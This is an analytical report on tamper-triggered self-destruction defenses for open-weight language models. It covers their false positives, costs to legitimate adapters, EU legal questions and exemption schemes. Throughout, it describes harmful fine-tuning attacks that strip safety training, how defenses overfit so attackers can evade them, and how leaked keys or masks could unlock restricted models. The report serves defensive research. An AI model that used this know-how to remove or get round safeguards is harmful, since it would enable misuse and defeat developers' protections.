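The developer could truthfully advertise an overall false-positive rate below 1 per cent even though the defense would ruin most runs in one group. If that group grew from 1 to 3 per cent of all runs and the largest group shrank by the same amount, the overall rate would more than double without any change to the defense. The overall rate is therefore meaningful only if the developer also publishes the assumed mix of users.

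### What a low rate means when misuse is rare

Even a low false-positive rate can affect more legitimate users than attackers, because there are probably many more legitimate users. Suppose people carry out 100,000 legitimate runs and 100 malicious ones on a defended model. These figures are invented too. If the defense has a false-positive rate of 1 per cent and degrades 90 per cent of malicious runs, then:

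legitimate models degraded = 100,000 × 0.01 = 1,000

malicious models degraded = 100 × 0.90 = 90

legitimate share = 1,000 ÷ 1,090 = 92 per cent

The 92 per cent mostly reflects how rare misuse is in the example, so it is a weaker argument against the defense than it looks. Nobody knows the real numbers. If the false-positive rate were only 0.1 per cent, 53 per cent of the degraded models would still belong to legitimate users. With 10,000 malicious runs and the original rates, the share would be 10 per cent.

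The share also gives every degraded model equal weight. In the original example, the defense ruins about 11 legitimate runs for each malicious one, so it is worthwhile if preventing one misuse is worth more than losing those 11 runs. That is easy to accept if the misuse could help someone make a biological weapon and the typical ruined run is a customer-service chatbot. It is much harder to accept if the misuse is writing insults and the ruined runs include medical models deployed with undetected damage.

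However, attackers can try again, so degrading 90 malicious runs may not stop 90 attackers. If each attempt has an independent 10 per cent chance of success, an attacker who makes 22 attempts has about a 90 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. If all 100 attackers were that persistent, the defense would stop only about ten of them, and stopping each one would have to justify ruining 100 legitimate runs. Attackers could also switch to an undefended model, which would reduce the benefit further. The defense might also discourage some people from trying at all, a benefit this calculation leaves out. Deciding whether the defense is worthwhile therefore requires estimates of the harm prevented and the attackers' persistence, as well as the two error rates.

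### Failures that nobody reports

Testing before release cannot cover everything that users will do. In March 2026, NIST described a growing need to monitor AI systems in real-world settings, even though evaluations before deployment are valuable. Monitoring is especially difficult for open-weight models because people train them privately.

The developer could invite users to report failed runs, with their settings and a description of their data. If a user was willing to share the data, the developer could repeat the run on the undefended model to check whether the defense was responsible. Confirmed reports would be valuable evidence that a problem exists, but they would not give a rate, because the developer would not know how many runs there had been. If the developer confirmed 50 cases and only one affected user in 20 made a report, there would be about 1,000 false positives, which is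 10 per cent of 10,000 runs or 1 per cent of 100,000.

A survey could ask users of defended and undefended models how often their fine-tuning fails. If the two groups do similar work, the difference between their failure rates would estimate the effect of the defense. But fine-tuning often fails for ordinary reasons, which makes small effects hard to detect. If 20 per cent of ordinary runs fail and the defense raises this to 21 per cent, a survey would need about 34,000 responses from each group to have a 90 per cent chance of detecting the difference, and a survey of a few hundred people could detect only severe damage.

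Public model hubs provide a third source. In February 2024, Rosati and colleagues searched Hugging Face for models trained to be harmful or unrestricted, and found 267 results for "uncensored" and 43 for "toxic". A similar search could count the medical, security and moderation models built from a defended model and from a similar undefended one. A large shortfall in one field for the defended model would be a reason to investigate, though users might have avoided that model because of its reputation.

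Developers can't estimate a failure rate from public fine-tuned models either, because people tend to upload the runs that worked. But many model pages list the training data and settings, which would help developers design realistic tests before the next release. A company that also sells hosted fine-tuning could, with its customers' permission, run a random sample of their jobs on both the defended and undefended models. These customers may differ from people who download weights, but the sample would include failures that nobody would have uploaded or reported.

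## Who bears the cost

When a fine-tuning run fails and nobody reports it, somebody still pays for it, and usually not the developer who added the defense.

The developer has to do only a small amount of extra computation, and only once. Yi and colleagues found that adding CTRAP made safety training 2.8 times slower and multiplied its use of GPU memory over time by about 3.5. Wang and colleagues report that SEAM training took about three times as long with the cosine term as without it. But SEAM needs only 500 training steps, very little compared with the original training of a large model.

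Yi and colleagues argue that the defense's one-time cost is spread over many later fine-tuning runs, which the defense doesn't slow down. This is reasonable for runs that don't trigger the trap, but it leaves out runs that do. They also assume a hosted service, whose provider would at least hear from a customer with a broken model. With downloaded weights, the user pays for the failed run and usually for the investigation too.

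As a hypothetical example, suppose each run costs a hospital $500 in computing and two days of an engineer's time at $600 a day. If the hospital tries five more settings before giving up on the model, those attempts cost $8,500. Ten hospitals with the same problem would spend $85,000 in total, because none could learn the cause from the others.

| Party | Possible gain | Possible cost | Would they notice the cost? |
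|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Reputation, perhaps legal cover | One-time training, lost users | Only if users complain |
| Adapter | Little directly | Failed runs, staff time, undetected errors | A collapse, yes; partial damage, often not |
| Adapter's patients or clients | The same protection as the public | Wrong answers from a damaged model | Rarely |
| Auditor | A test under the conditions a misuser would face | Extra runs, inconclusive results | Yes, if they also test general ability |
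| Public | Less misuse, if the defense holds | Weaker tools and less reliable audits | Hardly ever |

Who is harmed also depends on how badly the defense damages the model. A collapse harms only whoever fine-tuned the model, but partial damage can also harm patients or clients, who didn't choose the model and don't know that it has a defense.

### Why a triggered defense looks like an ordinary mistake

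Fine-tuning often damages models that have no tamper defense. The learning rate may be too high, or the model may lose skills that the new data don't use. An engineer who sees a damaged model will suspect these causes first.

Lowering the learning rate, the usual remedy, can seem to confirm the wrong diagnosis. In the attacks on SEAM, halving the rate from 0.0001 to 0.00005 raised the final general ability from 25.8 to 42.7 per cent. A hospital that saw a similar improvement would probably conclude that the rate had been the whole problem, and might then deploy a model still eight points worse than the one it had downloaded.

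Reading the model's answers may not help either. In Wang and colleagues' sample replies from these two settings, the damaged SEAM model still wrote complete, well-organised refusals at the lower rate. At the higher rate, it produced long strings of punctuation and common words such as "to", "the" and "you". A SEAM model can therefore lose a substantial part of its ability before its writing looks wrong. A broad decline on tests unrelated to the new task shows up earlier.

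CTRAP is easier to recognise once it has fully triggered, because the model repeats a fixed token such as "error". The developer can choose any token, so the sign is a single word repeated throughout answers to unrelated questions. The collapse is gradual, and it was slower when Yi and colleagues mixed benign data with the harmful data, so a partly triggered model might show the token only occasionally or not at all.

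Chen and colleagues train the model to give fluent but irrelevant answers to harmful prompts. These answers are SDD's most distinctive sign, and they appear before any fine-tuning. A user who sees them in a newly downloaded model has reason to suspect that SDD is present, but they don't show that the defense has triggered. The main sign of triggering is a general loss of ability, which is much harder to distinguish from an ordinary failure.

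The table compares the likely causes. The entries for ordinary failures describe typical cases, and there will be exceptions.

| Check | Learning rate too high | Ordinary forgetting | Triggered defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which abilities fall | Most of them | Mainly those the new data don't use | Most of them |
| What the answers look like | Often garbled or repetitive | Fluent, but weaker outside the new task | One repeated token (CTRAP), or fluent at first and then word strings (SEAM) |
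| Same settings, plainly harmless data | Similar damage | Depends on the data | Probably little damage |
| Matched run on the undefended model | Also fails | Shows a similar loss | Stays healthy |

Most users can't do the matched run, but the third check is a partial substitute that needs only the released model. A poison-control centre could repeat its toxicology run with the same settings and amount of text, but with text on another subject, such as hospital administration. If that run also ruins the model, the settings are probably the cause. If only the toxicology run does, the content matters, though ordinary forgetting can also vary with content. Training a similar undefended model on the toxicology data would give further evidence.

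Repeating the run with a new seed can rule out bad luck but little else. When Wang and colleagues repeated their main attacks, the standard deviation of the SEAM model's general ability was never more than 1.4 points, so damage from this defense recurs reliably. Because damage from an excessive learning rate also recurs reliably, a repeated run can't show which of the two is responsible.

Once a SEAM model has collapsed, more training is unlikely to repair it. Wang and colleagues report that their failed repairs used 50 times as much computing as the attack, though under their stated settings the model processed about 500 times as many examples. They tried only one learning rate, so better settings may exist, but a user who suspects a triggered defense is better off keeping the original download and not spending more money on repairs.

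### What the public gets in return

These burdens could be justified if the defense reliably prevented serious misuse. Zloczower and colleagues provide the best evidence on how long protection lasts. They applied six defenses to each of four models, then trained every defended model on 9,000 harmful examples for three passes at three learning rates. They scored harmfulness from 0 to 1 based on how useful the model's answers to harmful requests were.

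In all 72 defended runs, the model was more harmful at the end than at release, by an average of 0.372. On Llama-3.1-8B at the highest learning rate, the defenses made almost no difference to how harmful the model was at the end. The six defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended model finished at 0.528.

The count of 72 makes the defenses look somewhat worse than they were, since it includes a run in which harmfulness rose by only 0.022. A self-destruction defense can also succeed when harmfulness rises, as long as the model stops being useful. Only 24 of the runs used this kind of defense (CTRAP or SDD), and none used SEAM. Each run used a single seed.

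Some attacks succeeded only with a loss of the model's general ability. The CTRAP version of Zephyr-7B kept most of its ability even as its harmfulness rose from 0.028 to 0.521. The loss was much greater for a Qwen3-8B model defended with VAA, which trains refusals to survive changes in the weights. Its general ability fell from 45.5 to 25.5 per cent, while its harmfulness reached only 0.241. VAA is an anchoring defense, so self-destruction defenses aren't the only kind that can leave people who adapt a model with a much less capable one.

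VAA also produced the most durable protection in the study. On Zephyr-7B, it kept harmfulness at or below 0.069 throughout. But before any attack, the protected model scored 42.5 per cent on general ability, compared with 66.4 per cent for the undefended model, so everyone who downloaded it would lose about 24 points, whether or not anyone tried to misuse it.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation* that protection fails partly because each defense is overfitted to the attacker its developer simulated. They found this in all four defenses they tested, mostly on image generators and image classifiers. One defense was meant to stop an image generator from learning particular artists' styles. When the attack matched the simulation, the defended model's imitations of Kelly McKernan's paintings scored about 24 per cent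 lower on similarity than the undefended model's. When the attacker used different data for the same purpose, the defended model's imitations were slightly better than the undefended model's.

Li and colleagues trained the same defense against several versions of the attacker's data, but its protection still fell sharply when the real attack used another version. They warn that tests close to the simulated attack may create a "false sense of security". They tested only one of their four defenses on language models, and none of the four is CTRAP, SDD or SEAM, so the result may not carry over fully to those methods.

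If self-destruction defenses overfit in the same way, they could harm the wrong people. They would be most likely to damage runs that resemble the developer's simulation, whoever carried them out. A determined attacker has a reason to find out what the developer assumed and do something else, while a toxicology team whose run happens to match those assumptions doesn't expect to trigger a defense and so has no reason to avoid it.

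### Whether delay is enough

Supporters of these defenses can reply that a defense doesn't have to last forever. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (Rosati et al.) distinguishes between strong and weak resistance. A model has strong resistance if it never becomes harmful, however long the attacker trains, and weak resistance if the attack takes at least a certain number of steps, ideally more than the attacker's budget allows.

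Weak tamper resistance could still deter many people. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that many users of open-weight models won't have the skill or incentive to remove safeguards, but that highly motivated malicious actors remain a concern. A self-destruction defense may particularly discourage novice misusers, who might give up after following a published recipe and getting a broken model without knowing why. The same confusion can also waste weeks of work at a hospital fine-tuning the model for legitimate use.

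One difficulty with this reply is that the measured delays are often short. In most of the runs by Zloczower and colleagues, the defended model's harmfulness rose during the first pass through the data, after about as much training as the undefended model's. If an attack normally costs $50, even a tenfold increase would bring it only to $500. That might deter someone who is merely curious, but probably not someone planning a serious crime.

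Unskilled misusers can also download a harmful version that a skilled person has posted. Deterring novices therefore works best when no skilled person wants to share such a version, or when hosting sites remove it quickly. It may work better for unusual and dangerous specialties than for general "uncensored" chatbots, which already have a large audience.

### How users might respond

Legitimate users who can't explain why fine-tuning failed will probably switch to another model. Switching is easy while good undefended models are available, and it limits the harm to these users. But misusers can switch just as easily, so a defense in one model may do little to protect the public while making that model less popular. The developer would see downloads fall without learning that the defense was responsible.

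The users who leave are likely to be the ones the developer most needs to hear from. Companies that train the model on customer-service conversations may have no trouble and stay, while toxicologists and malware analysts go elsewhere. Complaints would then become rarer even if the defense still harmed specialists just as much, and the developer could mistake the drop in complaints for an improvement.

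If most good models had such defenses, switching models would no longer solve the problem. Rosati and colleagues warn that untrainable models create social pressure to undo defenses for harmless reasons, and this warning would then matter more. Hospitals and universities have skilled engineers and a respectable motive. If they worked together to restore a model and shared what they learned, misusers could use it too, and it would be hard to condemn the people who did the work. False positives can therefore weaken a defense as well as harm the legitimate users they affect.

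### What the EU's AI Act requires of adapters

A company that fine-tunes an open-weight model in the European Union generally does not take on the original developer's duties. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that someone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes its provider under the AI Act only in exceptional cases, when the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. According to *General-purpose AI models*, a guide by the law firm CMS, this figure is a rule of thumb, and the underlying test is whether the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk change significantly.

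Almost no fine-tuning comes near the threshold. Cisco trained its security model on 5.1 billion tokens, starting from a Llama model of the same size that Meta had trained on about 15 trillion. Cisco's training therefore used roughly 0.03 per cent of the original compute, about a thousandth of the limit. A run that triggered a self-destruction defense would drastically change a model's capabilities with even less compute, and the rule probably wasn't written with this case in mind.

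An adapter can still have other duties, including risk management, data governance and human oversight, if the finished product is a high-risk AI system, such as a tool for prioritising emergency patients. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that a new regulation postponed the main deadline for such systems to 2 December 2027 without changing these duties. An adapter with these duties would have to manage the risk of a damaged model, possibly without knowing that the model contained a defense.

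The Act does not mention tamper-triggered defenses, so a developer's duty to disclose one depends on more general rules. Providers of general-purpose models must normally tell companies that build on their models about the models' capabilities and limitations, and collapsing during some kinds of training is arguably a limitation. But the Act exempts many open-source models from this duty. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* explains that the licence must let people use, modify and distribute the model, that the developer must not charge for it, and that models with systemic risk don't qualify. The developers of the most capable models therefore have the clearest duty to disclose. It is unclear whether a model still counts as free to modify if some modifications break it.

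### Who pays when a damaged model injures someone

The EU has also rewritten its rules on defective products. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for defects even if they were not careless, and expressly counts software as a product. It covers only products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026, so no court has yet applied it to a fine-tuned model.

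Only natural persons can claim under the directive, for losses such as injury, damaged private property or the destruction of personal data. It excludes damage to the defective product itself and to property used only for professional purposes. A hospital therefore can't use it to recover the cost of a ruined model, wasted computing or staff time. The hospital would have to rely on contract or other national law, but open-weight licences such as Apache 2.0 generally provide the model "as is", without a warranty.

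A patient is in a better position. If a company fine-tunes a defended model into a dosing assistant, the defense partly damages the model, and a patient receives a harmful dose, the patient could claim from the company as the assistant's manufacturer. A court could order the company to disclose evidence, and could presume that the assistant was defective if the company refused. It could also presume a defect or a causal link if the patient showed that it was likely but found it excessively difficult to prove for technical reasons. The company could not exclude its liability to the patient by contract.

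Whether the company could pass some of the cost back to the model's developer is much less certain. The developer might raise several objections:

- The model is not covered. The directive excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, which may protect a university laboratory. A business that gives away weights to attract customers would find this harder to argue, since supply can be commercial even when it is free. The recitals, as reproduced in Lexaris' *Monitoring Gesetzessammlung*, also distinguish software from mere information, and courts may have to decide which of these a file of weights is.
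- The company became the manufacturer by changing the model. This rule applies to substantial modifications made outside the original manufacturer's control. But "control" includes consenting to a modification, and an open licence that invites fine-tuning might count as consent. If product-safety rules set no threshold of their own, a modification is substantial only if the developer's initial risk assessment did not foresee the change. A developer who built in a defense against fine-tuning plainly foresaw some of it.
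- The defect arose after release. The model worked until the company trained it. The company could answer that the tendency to break was already in the weights, because the developer had put it there.

The company may have its own defense against the patient's claim, because someone who modifies a product is not liable if the defect relates to a part the modification did not affect. This would be hard to show after full-parameter training, since every weight may have changed. It would be easier with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged, but the damage would still come from the original and added weights together.

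A tamper-triggered defense could reduce the developer's legal exposure in some cases and increase it in others. If a criminal fine-tunes the model and injures someone, the victim might argue that the model was defective because its safeguards were so easy to remove. A third party's role in the injury does not by itself reduce the developer's liability, so evidence of a serious defense could help the developer. But the defense itself could be the defect if it degrades a model that someone legitimately fine-tuned for medical use and a patient is injured as a result.

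New legislation may change the position again. The EU has withdrawn a separate proposal on AI liability. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) discusses the resulting gaps with Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, including the difficulty of deciding which developer or adapter in a chain is responsible. Later that month, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that lawmakers were divided over whether to bring such rules back.

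The product directive gives developers a reason to disclose their defenses voluntarily. A court deciding whether a product is defective must consider the instructions that came with it, so a developer who warns that training on toxicology text may impair the model has a stronger position than one who says nothing. The warning would shift some of the legal risk to an adapter who ignored it, but it would also let a poison-control centre choose a different model before spending anything on training.

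## Building exemptions into the model or its release

A warning lets a poison-control centre avoid a defended model, but the centre still can't use it. To keep such users, a developer needs a carve-out, an arrangement that lets a class of legitimate users train the model without setting off its defense. Much of the relevant research had other aims, such as protecting a company's intellectual property, so any estimate of how well its methods would work alongside a self-destruction defense is largely inference.

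### Narrowing the trigger

SEAM and CTRAP use ordinary data to keep the model useful. A developer could add clinical notes, threat reports and labelled moderation examples to that data so that the defense treats training on them as benign.

With SEAM, the result depends on how the developer adds them. SEAM turns the benign gradient away from the harmful one, but the benign gradient is an average. Suppose 90 per cent of the benign data have a cosine of −0.8 with the harmful gradient, and the other 10 per cent are medical data with a cosine of +0.5. If all the gradients are equally long, the average still points away from harm (0.9 × (−0.8) + 0.1 × 0.5 = −0.67), although medical training would push the weights partly toward it. Giving each field its own term would avoid this:

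L = L_unlearn + α · L_refuse + β · [cos(g_h, g_ordinary) + cos(g_h, g_medical) + cos(g_h, g_security)]

If this worked, the medical user would be protected, because a small step of medical training would also improve ordinary ability. Two directions that each have a cosine of −0.8 with a third must have a cosine of at least 0.28 with each other (0.8² − 0.6²). This guarantee holds only near the released weights, and a long training run could move outside that region.

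CTRAP needs a different change because its ordinary data keep the model useful at release but don't affect what happens after later training. The developer would have to simulate a step of medical training as well as a harmful one, and penalise any loss of general ability after the medical step.

A developer can also remove harmless text from the proxy harmful data. *Deep Ignorance* describes a way to do this, although it used the method to filter pretraining data. A keyword list flagged documents containing at least two suspicious terms, such as "pathogen". A small classifier, trained partly on expert-labelled examples of hazardous and general biology, then cleared the flagged documents that looked harmless. In the final phase of pretraining, the keyword list alone would have removed 9.4 per cent of documents, and adding the classifier reduced this to 5.0 per cent.

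These changes need little computing, and most of the effort goes into checking whether they have weakened protection. They may well have, since unlearning in *The WMDP Benchmark* also worked less well when the harmless text resembled the hazardous text. The developer should repeat every attack on the original and narrowed defenses, and add attacks disguised as exempt work, such as requests for poisoning advice written as clinical cases. It should also measure false positives on medical datasets it did not use to build the exemption.

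A narrower trigger would mainly help medical teams, moderators who train models on labels, and security teams that summarise or classify threats, but it can't help red teams or auditors whose training deliberately imitates an attacker's.

### Two checkpoints

A developer who adds a self-destruction defense to a finished model still has the undefended version, and could give it to vetted users while publishing only the defended weights. This takes almost no extra computing. It helps every vetted user, including red teams and auditors, because the undefended version has no trigger for fine-tuning to set off.

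A single leak would defeat the scheme, because the developer could not recall the leaked copy. If each holder independently had a 1 per cent chance of leaking the weights in a year, the chance of at least one leak that year would be 18 per cent with 20 holders and 63 per cent with 100. Attackers would then use the leaked version, while hospitals without special access would still have the defended one. The defense would mostly burden honest users, and the developer might do better to release the undefended version to everyone.

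Some precautions could make a leak less likely. Casper and colleagues describe watermarks in a model's weights that can identify an individual copy, so a developer could trace a leak, though not reverse it. Watermarks that are both robust and hard to notice remain difficult to make. Casper and colleagues also discuss hardware locking, which ties a model to certified machines but requires specialised, secure hardware that many organisations could not afford.

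Since publishing a fully retrained model would amount to a leak, a vetted team could publish only a LoRA adapter for others to attach to the defended model. This might work if the adapter was trained on data far from the proxy harmful data. If the data was closer, attaching the adapter could damage the defended model much as training would, because it changes the weights in a similar direction.

### A key that rearranges the weights

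A developer can release the same weights to everyone and give vetted users a secret key that changes how the weights work. The key has to act on the weights themselves. *Key-Conditioned Orthonormal Transform Gating (K-OTG)* (Khan, 2025) describes a server that scrambles a model's internal state unless a request has the right key. The method relies on nobody being able to bypass the scrambling step, but someone who had downloaded the model could delete that step.

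*Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (El Feghali, Patel and colleagues, 2026) presents Tiered Language Models, which instead hide a second model in the arrangement of the weights. Each has a public configuration that anyone can run and a keyed one for authorized users. The key is a list of swaps. Each swap exchanges a small processing unit (an attention head or a neuron) in one layer with a similar unit in another. Together the swaps move about 5 per cent of the weights without changing their values.

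Training has two stages. During pretraining, the model learns from ordinary text in both configurations. The swappable weights learn only from the keyed configuration's errors, while the other weights learn from both, so the public configuration comes to depend less on the swappable weights. The developer then freezes the other weights and trains the swappable ones on private data in the keyed configuration:

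L = L_private + β · KL(original public model ‖ current public model)

The KL term measures how far the public model's predictions have moved from the original ones, and so discourages changes that outsiders would notice.

El Feghali and colleagues tested three private abilities on models of 180 and 650 million parameters. After training on Spanish, the keyed configuration improved at Spanish but the public one did not, and neither became noticeably worse at English. After instruction training, the keyed configuration won more than 85 per cent of comparisons on AlpacaEval, while the public one won about 15 per cent. The keyed configuration memorised all the facts in 400 invented biographies, and the public one recalled none. In a further test, three keys opened three levels of access, each with another language.

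Training the keyed configuration at every twentieth step added only about 5 per cent to the pretraining computation. The 180-million-parameter model also needed about 6 per cent more training steps to predict ordinary text as well as a standard model. However, a developer can't add the key to a finished model, because rearranging weights that were not trained for it destroys what the model has learned.

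The key was hard to guess. Accuracy on the biographies stayed near zero with up to 90 per cent of the swaps. A simple detector could partly identify which weights were swappable, but not how to rearrange them. El Feghali and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only three kinds of attack, have no cryptographic proof of security, and don't know whether the method works in much larger models.

They did not test a self-destruction defense, and the public configuration has no special protection against harmful fine-tuning. In one attack, they trained the public configuration on half of the biographies. It memorised them about as fast as an ordinary model did, but recalled none of the private facts in the other half, even after 100 passes. But nobody can work out one invented biography from another, whereas training the public model on enough virology text would presumably teach it virology.

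To exempt legitimate users with this method, a developer would have to put the trap in the public configuration but not the keyed one. A hospital could then apply the key and fine-tune the model safely. It is unclear whether this is possible, because about 95 per cent of the weights are identical and in the same positions in both configurations, so the trap would have to depend on the other 5 per cent.

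A leaked key would be as damaging as a leaked checkpoint, and much easier to share. El Feghali and colleagues estimate that the key for a model with 100 billion parameters would be about 266 kibibytes, small enough to email, while the model would need about 200 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. The developer couldn't change the key for copies that people had already downloaded. A user could also leak the key by accident. If a hospital published a lightly fine-tuned keyed model, others could probably match its units to those in the public model and reconstruct the swaps. *Locket* (2025) avoids secret credentials because users can share them, and instead attaches adapters that restrict each client's access. That suits a hosted service, but someone with the weights could leave the adapters off.

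### Keys that control updates

*Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) uses part of the model as the key. Its method, AdaLoc, finds the 5 per cent of neurons with the largest total weights and sets those weights to zero in the distributed model. An authorized user restores the missing values and then trains only those weights. Since the rest of the model never changes, removing the key disables the updated model too.

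In one test, an image classifier trained on handwritten digits was adapted to CIFAR-100, a set of pictures in 100 categories. It reached 88.9 per cent accuracy with the key and 1.0 per cent without it, which is no better than guessing. An attacker with a fifth of the training data could raise the locked model's accuracy only to 6.1 per cent.

In three of nine text-classification comparisons, training only the key left the model more than two points behind full fine-tuning. The largest gap was on a test of sentiment in tweets, where one model scored 66.2 per cent with key-only training and 74.5 per cent with full fine-tuning. An authorized hospital that could train only the key might therefore get a worse model than full fine-tuning would produce.

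AdaLoc also doesn't suit an open release, because the model is useless without the key. Its developers did not test it on models that generate text, with a self-destruction defense, or against attackers who exploit knowledge of how it selects the key. Restricting authorized users to changing 5 per cent of the weights would not by itself make a self-destruction model safe to train, because those changes could still trigger the self-destruction.

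Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) describe a more direct precedent for a keyed exemption in *Towards Building Non-Fine-Tunable Foundation Models*. Their method, Private Mask Pre-Training, is designed to make fine-tuning difficult for anyone without permission. Early in pretraining, they choose 70 per cent of the weights, train only those, and leave the rest at their random starting values. They release all the weights but keep the list of trained ones, called the mask, secret. A user with the mask can limit fine-tuning to the trained weights, while a user without it changes both kinds, which disrupts what the model has learned.

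In tests on a model of about 1.1 billion parameters, full-parameter training without the mask lowered all nine scores on a set of standard language tasks by an average of 9.1 points, compared with training an ordinary model. If a two-point drop is the threshold for degradation, eight of the nine results would be false positives, since the tasks were harmless ones such as classifying film reviews. The method thus reverses the usual aim of a carve-out, because it harms legitimate users unless they have permission.

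Training with the mask worked as well as or better than training without it, but only partly made up for the loss. The evidence that the method preserves a model's original ability is also weak. The developers pretrained the model on only about 164 million tokens, and before fine-tuning, both versions scored close to chance on several tasks. An attacker might find part of the mask. The developers argue that gradient sizes don't reveal it reliably, but their plot leaves out gradients near zero, most of which belong to the untrained weights.

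### Filtering the pretraining data

A developer can do without the trigger by keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model. *Deep Ignorance* trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens, with and without text related to biological threats filtered out. Filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computation. The filtered models resisted much longer attacks than models with safeguards added after pretraining.

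General medical teams would benefit most. They could fine-tune without risking a collapse, and they would be unlikely to undo the safeguard by accident, since training on Wikipedia text didn't restore the filtered knowledge. The published tests don't show how much virology an infectious-disease team would lose. The researchers left virology out of their test of harmless biology because it overlapped too much with the hazardous questions.

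That team could train on more text. The longest attack used only a small fraction of the text that Cisco used for its security model, so a well-funded specialist might succeed where that attack failed. The team could also supply the missing knowledge with each question. The filtered models did well on questions about hazardous biology when the prompt included a passage with the answer, so a hospital could connect the model to a library of papers, though attackers could do the same. Adding circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's response to hazardous text, blocked this method, but it would also prevent the hospital from using it.

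Filtering seems to protect against misuse that depends on scientific knowledge, but not against toxicity or willingness to comply with harmful requests, so it would do little against "uncensored" chatbots. Casper and colleagues also report that filtering was ineffective when OpenAI applied it to gpt-oss. Developers may discover such a failure only after a long training run, and may have to start again to correct it.

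### Confining knowledge to removable parts

Several recent methods keep dangerous knowledge in parts of the model that the developer can remove before release. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026), Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues give every layer a small module for each sensitive field. In their main experiment, on an 800-million-parameter model, the fields were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and code in Lisp, a relatively rare programming language. Text from a field always trained that field's module, but trained the shared weights only about half the time. The knowledge therefore collected in the module, and removing the module left a model similar to one trained on data with that field filtered out.

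The developer could publish the model without the modules, then give the virology module to a vetted laboratory and the cybersecurity module to a vetted security team. Each module had 49.2 million parameters, about 98 megabytes at two bytes per parameter. A leaked module would expose only its own field, whereas a leaked undefended checkpoint would expose everything. Users with several needs could combine modules without losing performance.

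The method was also less sensitive to labelling mistakes than data filtering. When the researchers labelled only half of the training data, the model without the relevant modules predicted text in the removed fields about as well as an ordinary model that had completed 60 per cent of its training. The model trained on filtered data did about as well as an ordinary model at 85 per cent. Ordinary language skill also helps a model predict specialist text, so these percentages don't measure how much of the subject each model knew.

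The evidence on resistance to attacks is limited. Roland and colleagues tried to restore the removed abilities with about 0.5 million tokens per field, roughly a six-hundredth of the longest attack in *Deep Ignorance*. They tested models with up to 5 billion parameters and did not test whether the separation lasts through instruction training. They also acknowledge that no method may be able to separate abilities that overlap heavily. Defensive and offensive security may be an example.

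Two related methods differ in when the developer isolates hazardous knowledge. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) reserves some of the model's existing parameters for a dangerous field during pretraining. Unlabelled text from that field also tended to update those parameters. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) starts with a pretrained mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its subnetworks, called experts, for each token. It moves hazardous knowledge into new experts. The developer removes these experts before public release, while authorized research and defense users keep the full model. Because the second method starts with a pretrained model, it is more practical for a developer who has already paid for pretraining, but the full model creates the same leak risk as any second checkpoint.

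### Fine-tuning on the developer's computers

A developer could publish the defended weights and also offer hosted fine-tuning of the undefended model, whose weights would stay on the developer's computers. The developer would pay for data review, security and computing, or pass those costs on to customers.

Data review can miss harmful data or reject legitimate data. Casper and colleagues note that detecting disguised harmful data is still unsolved, and that researchers have used fine-tuning services to remove safeguards. Reviewers could also reject a security team's legitimate malware dataset because it looks like an attacker's, although the team could then explain its work.

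Hospitals may be unable to send patient records to a developer, or may want a model that runs on their own machines. The hospital and the developer could each run part of the model, but this slows the model down, and attackers can easily reconstruct the developer's part if it is small. If the hospital can share its data, the developer could instead train an undefended copy on it, add the self-destruction defense afterward and send the hospital the defended weights. The defense could not interrupt the medical training, though it might still damage what the model had just learned. The hospital would also have to return to the developer for any update that might trigger the defense.

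Auditors who used the service would need control over the data and settings, access to the full results, and a guarantee that the developer would not block a run for looking dangerous.

### Which option suits which user

The most practical combination for a developer set on releasing a self-destruction model is probably a narrower trigger for everyone and hosted access to the undefended checkpoint for specialists and auditors. Neither requires new pretraining, and the undefended weights stay in one place. A developer who has not yet begun pretraining should also consider filtering or removable modules, which might make the trigger unnecessary for some scientific risks. The ratings below are judgments based on how each option works, and nobody has compared the options directly.

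| Option | Medical user | Security user | Auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrower trigger | Good for most clinical data, less certain for toxicology and virology | Helps with reports and classification, but not with writing attacks | Little help |
| Two checkpoints | Works for vetted hospitals | Works, but restricts what the team can publish | Very good, since the auditor can compare both versions |
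| Key | Possible in principle, untested with a trap | The same, and publishing a model could expose the key | Useful only if the key fully disables the trap |
| Filtered data | Good for general medicine, poor for infectious disease | Uncertain, because attack and defense share knowledge | Training is safe, but shows only what the filtered model can learn |
| Removable modules | Good if specialists can get the module they need | Good if the module contains most of the relevant knowledge | Good, since the auditor can test with and without each module |
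| Hosted fine-tuning | Good if patient data can leave the hospital | Good if reviewers accept malware and exploits | Good if the auditor controls the test |

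## Verifying who may train without the defense

A developer who reserves an undefended checkpoint, a key or a removable module for legitimate users has to decide who those users are. No widely used open-weight model is known to have a self-destruction defense, so developers have no working exemption scheme to copy. The closest examples are programs in which OpenAI and Anthropic relax the safeguards on their hosted models for vetted users.

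### Hosted programs for security work

Anthropic's generally available models block most cybersecurity work. *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) explains that Anthropic had been making exceptions through two programs for six months. Project Glasswing gave Claude Mythos, Anthropic's strongest model for security, to organisations that protect the most critical software. The Cyber Verification Program loosened the safeguards on other Claude models for vetted security professionals. In October 2026, Anthropic added Mythos models to the Cyber Verification Program and split the program into three tiers, which Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes.

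| Tier | Examples of permitted work | Who can apply | User limit | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Malware analysis, incident response | Organisations and individuals | None by default | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorized penetration testing, writing exploits | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Testing power grids or transfers between banks | Organisations | 25 | None |

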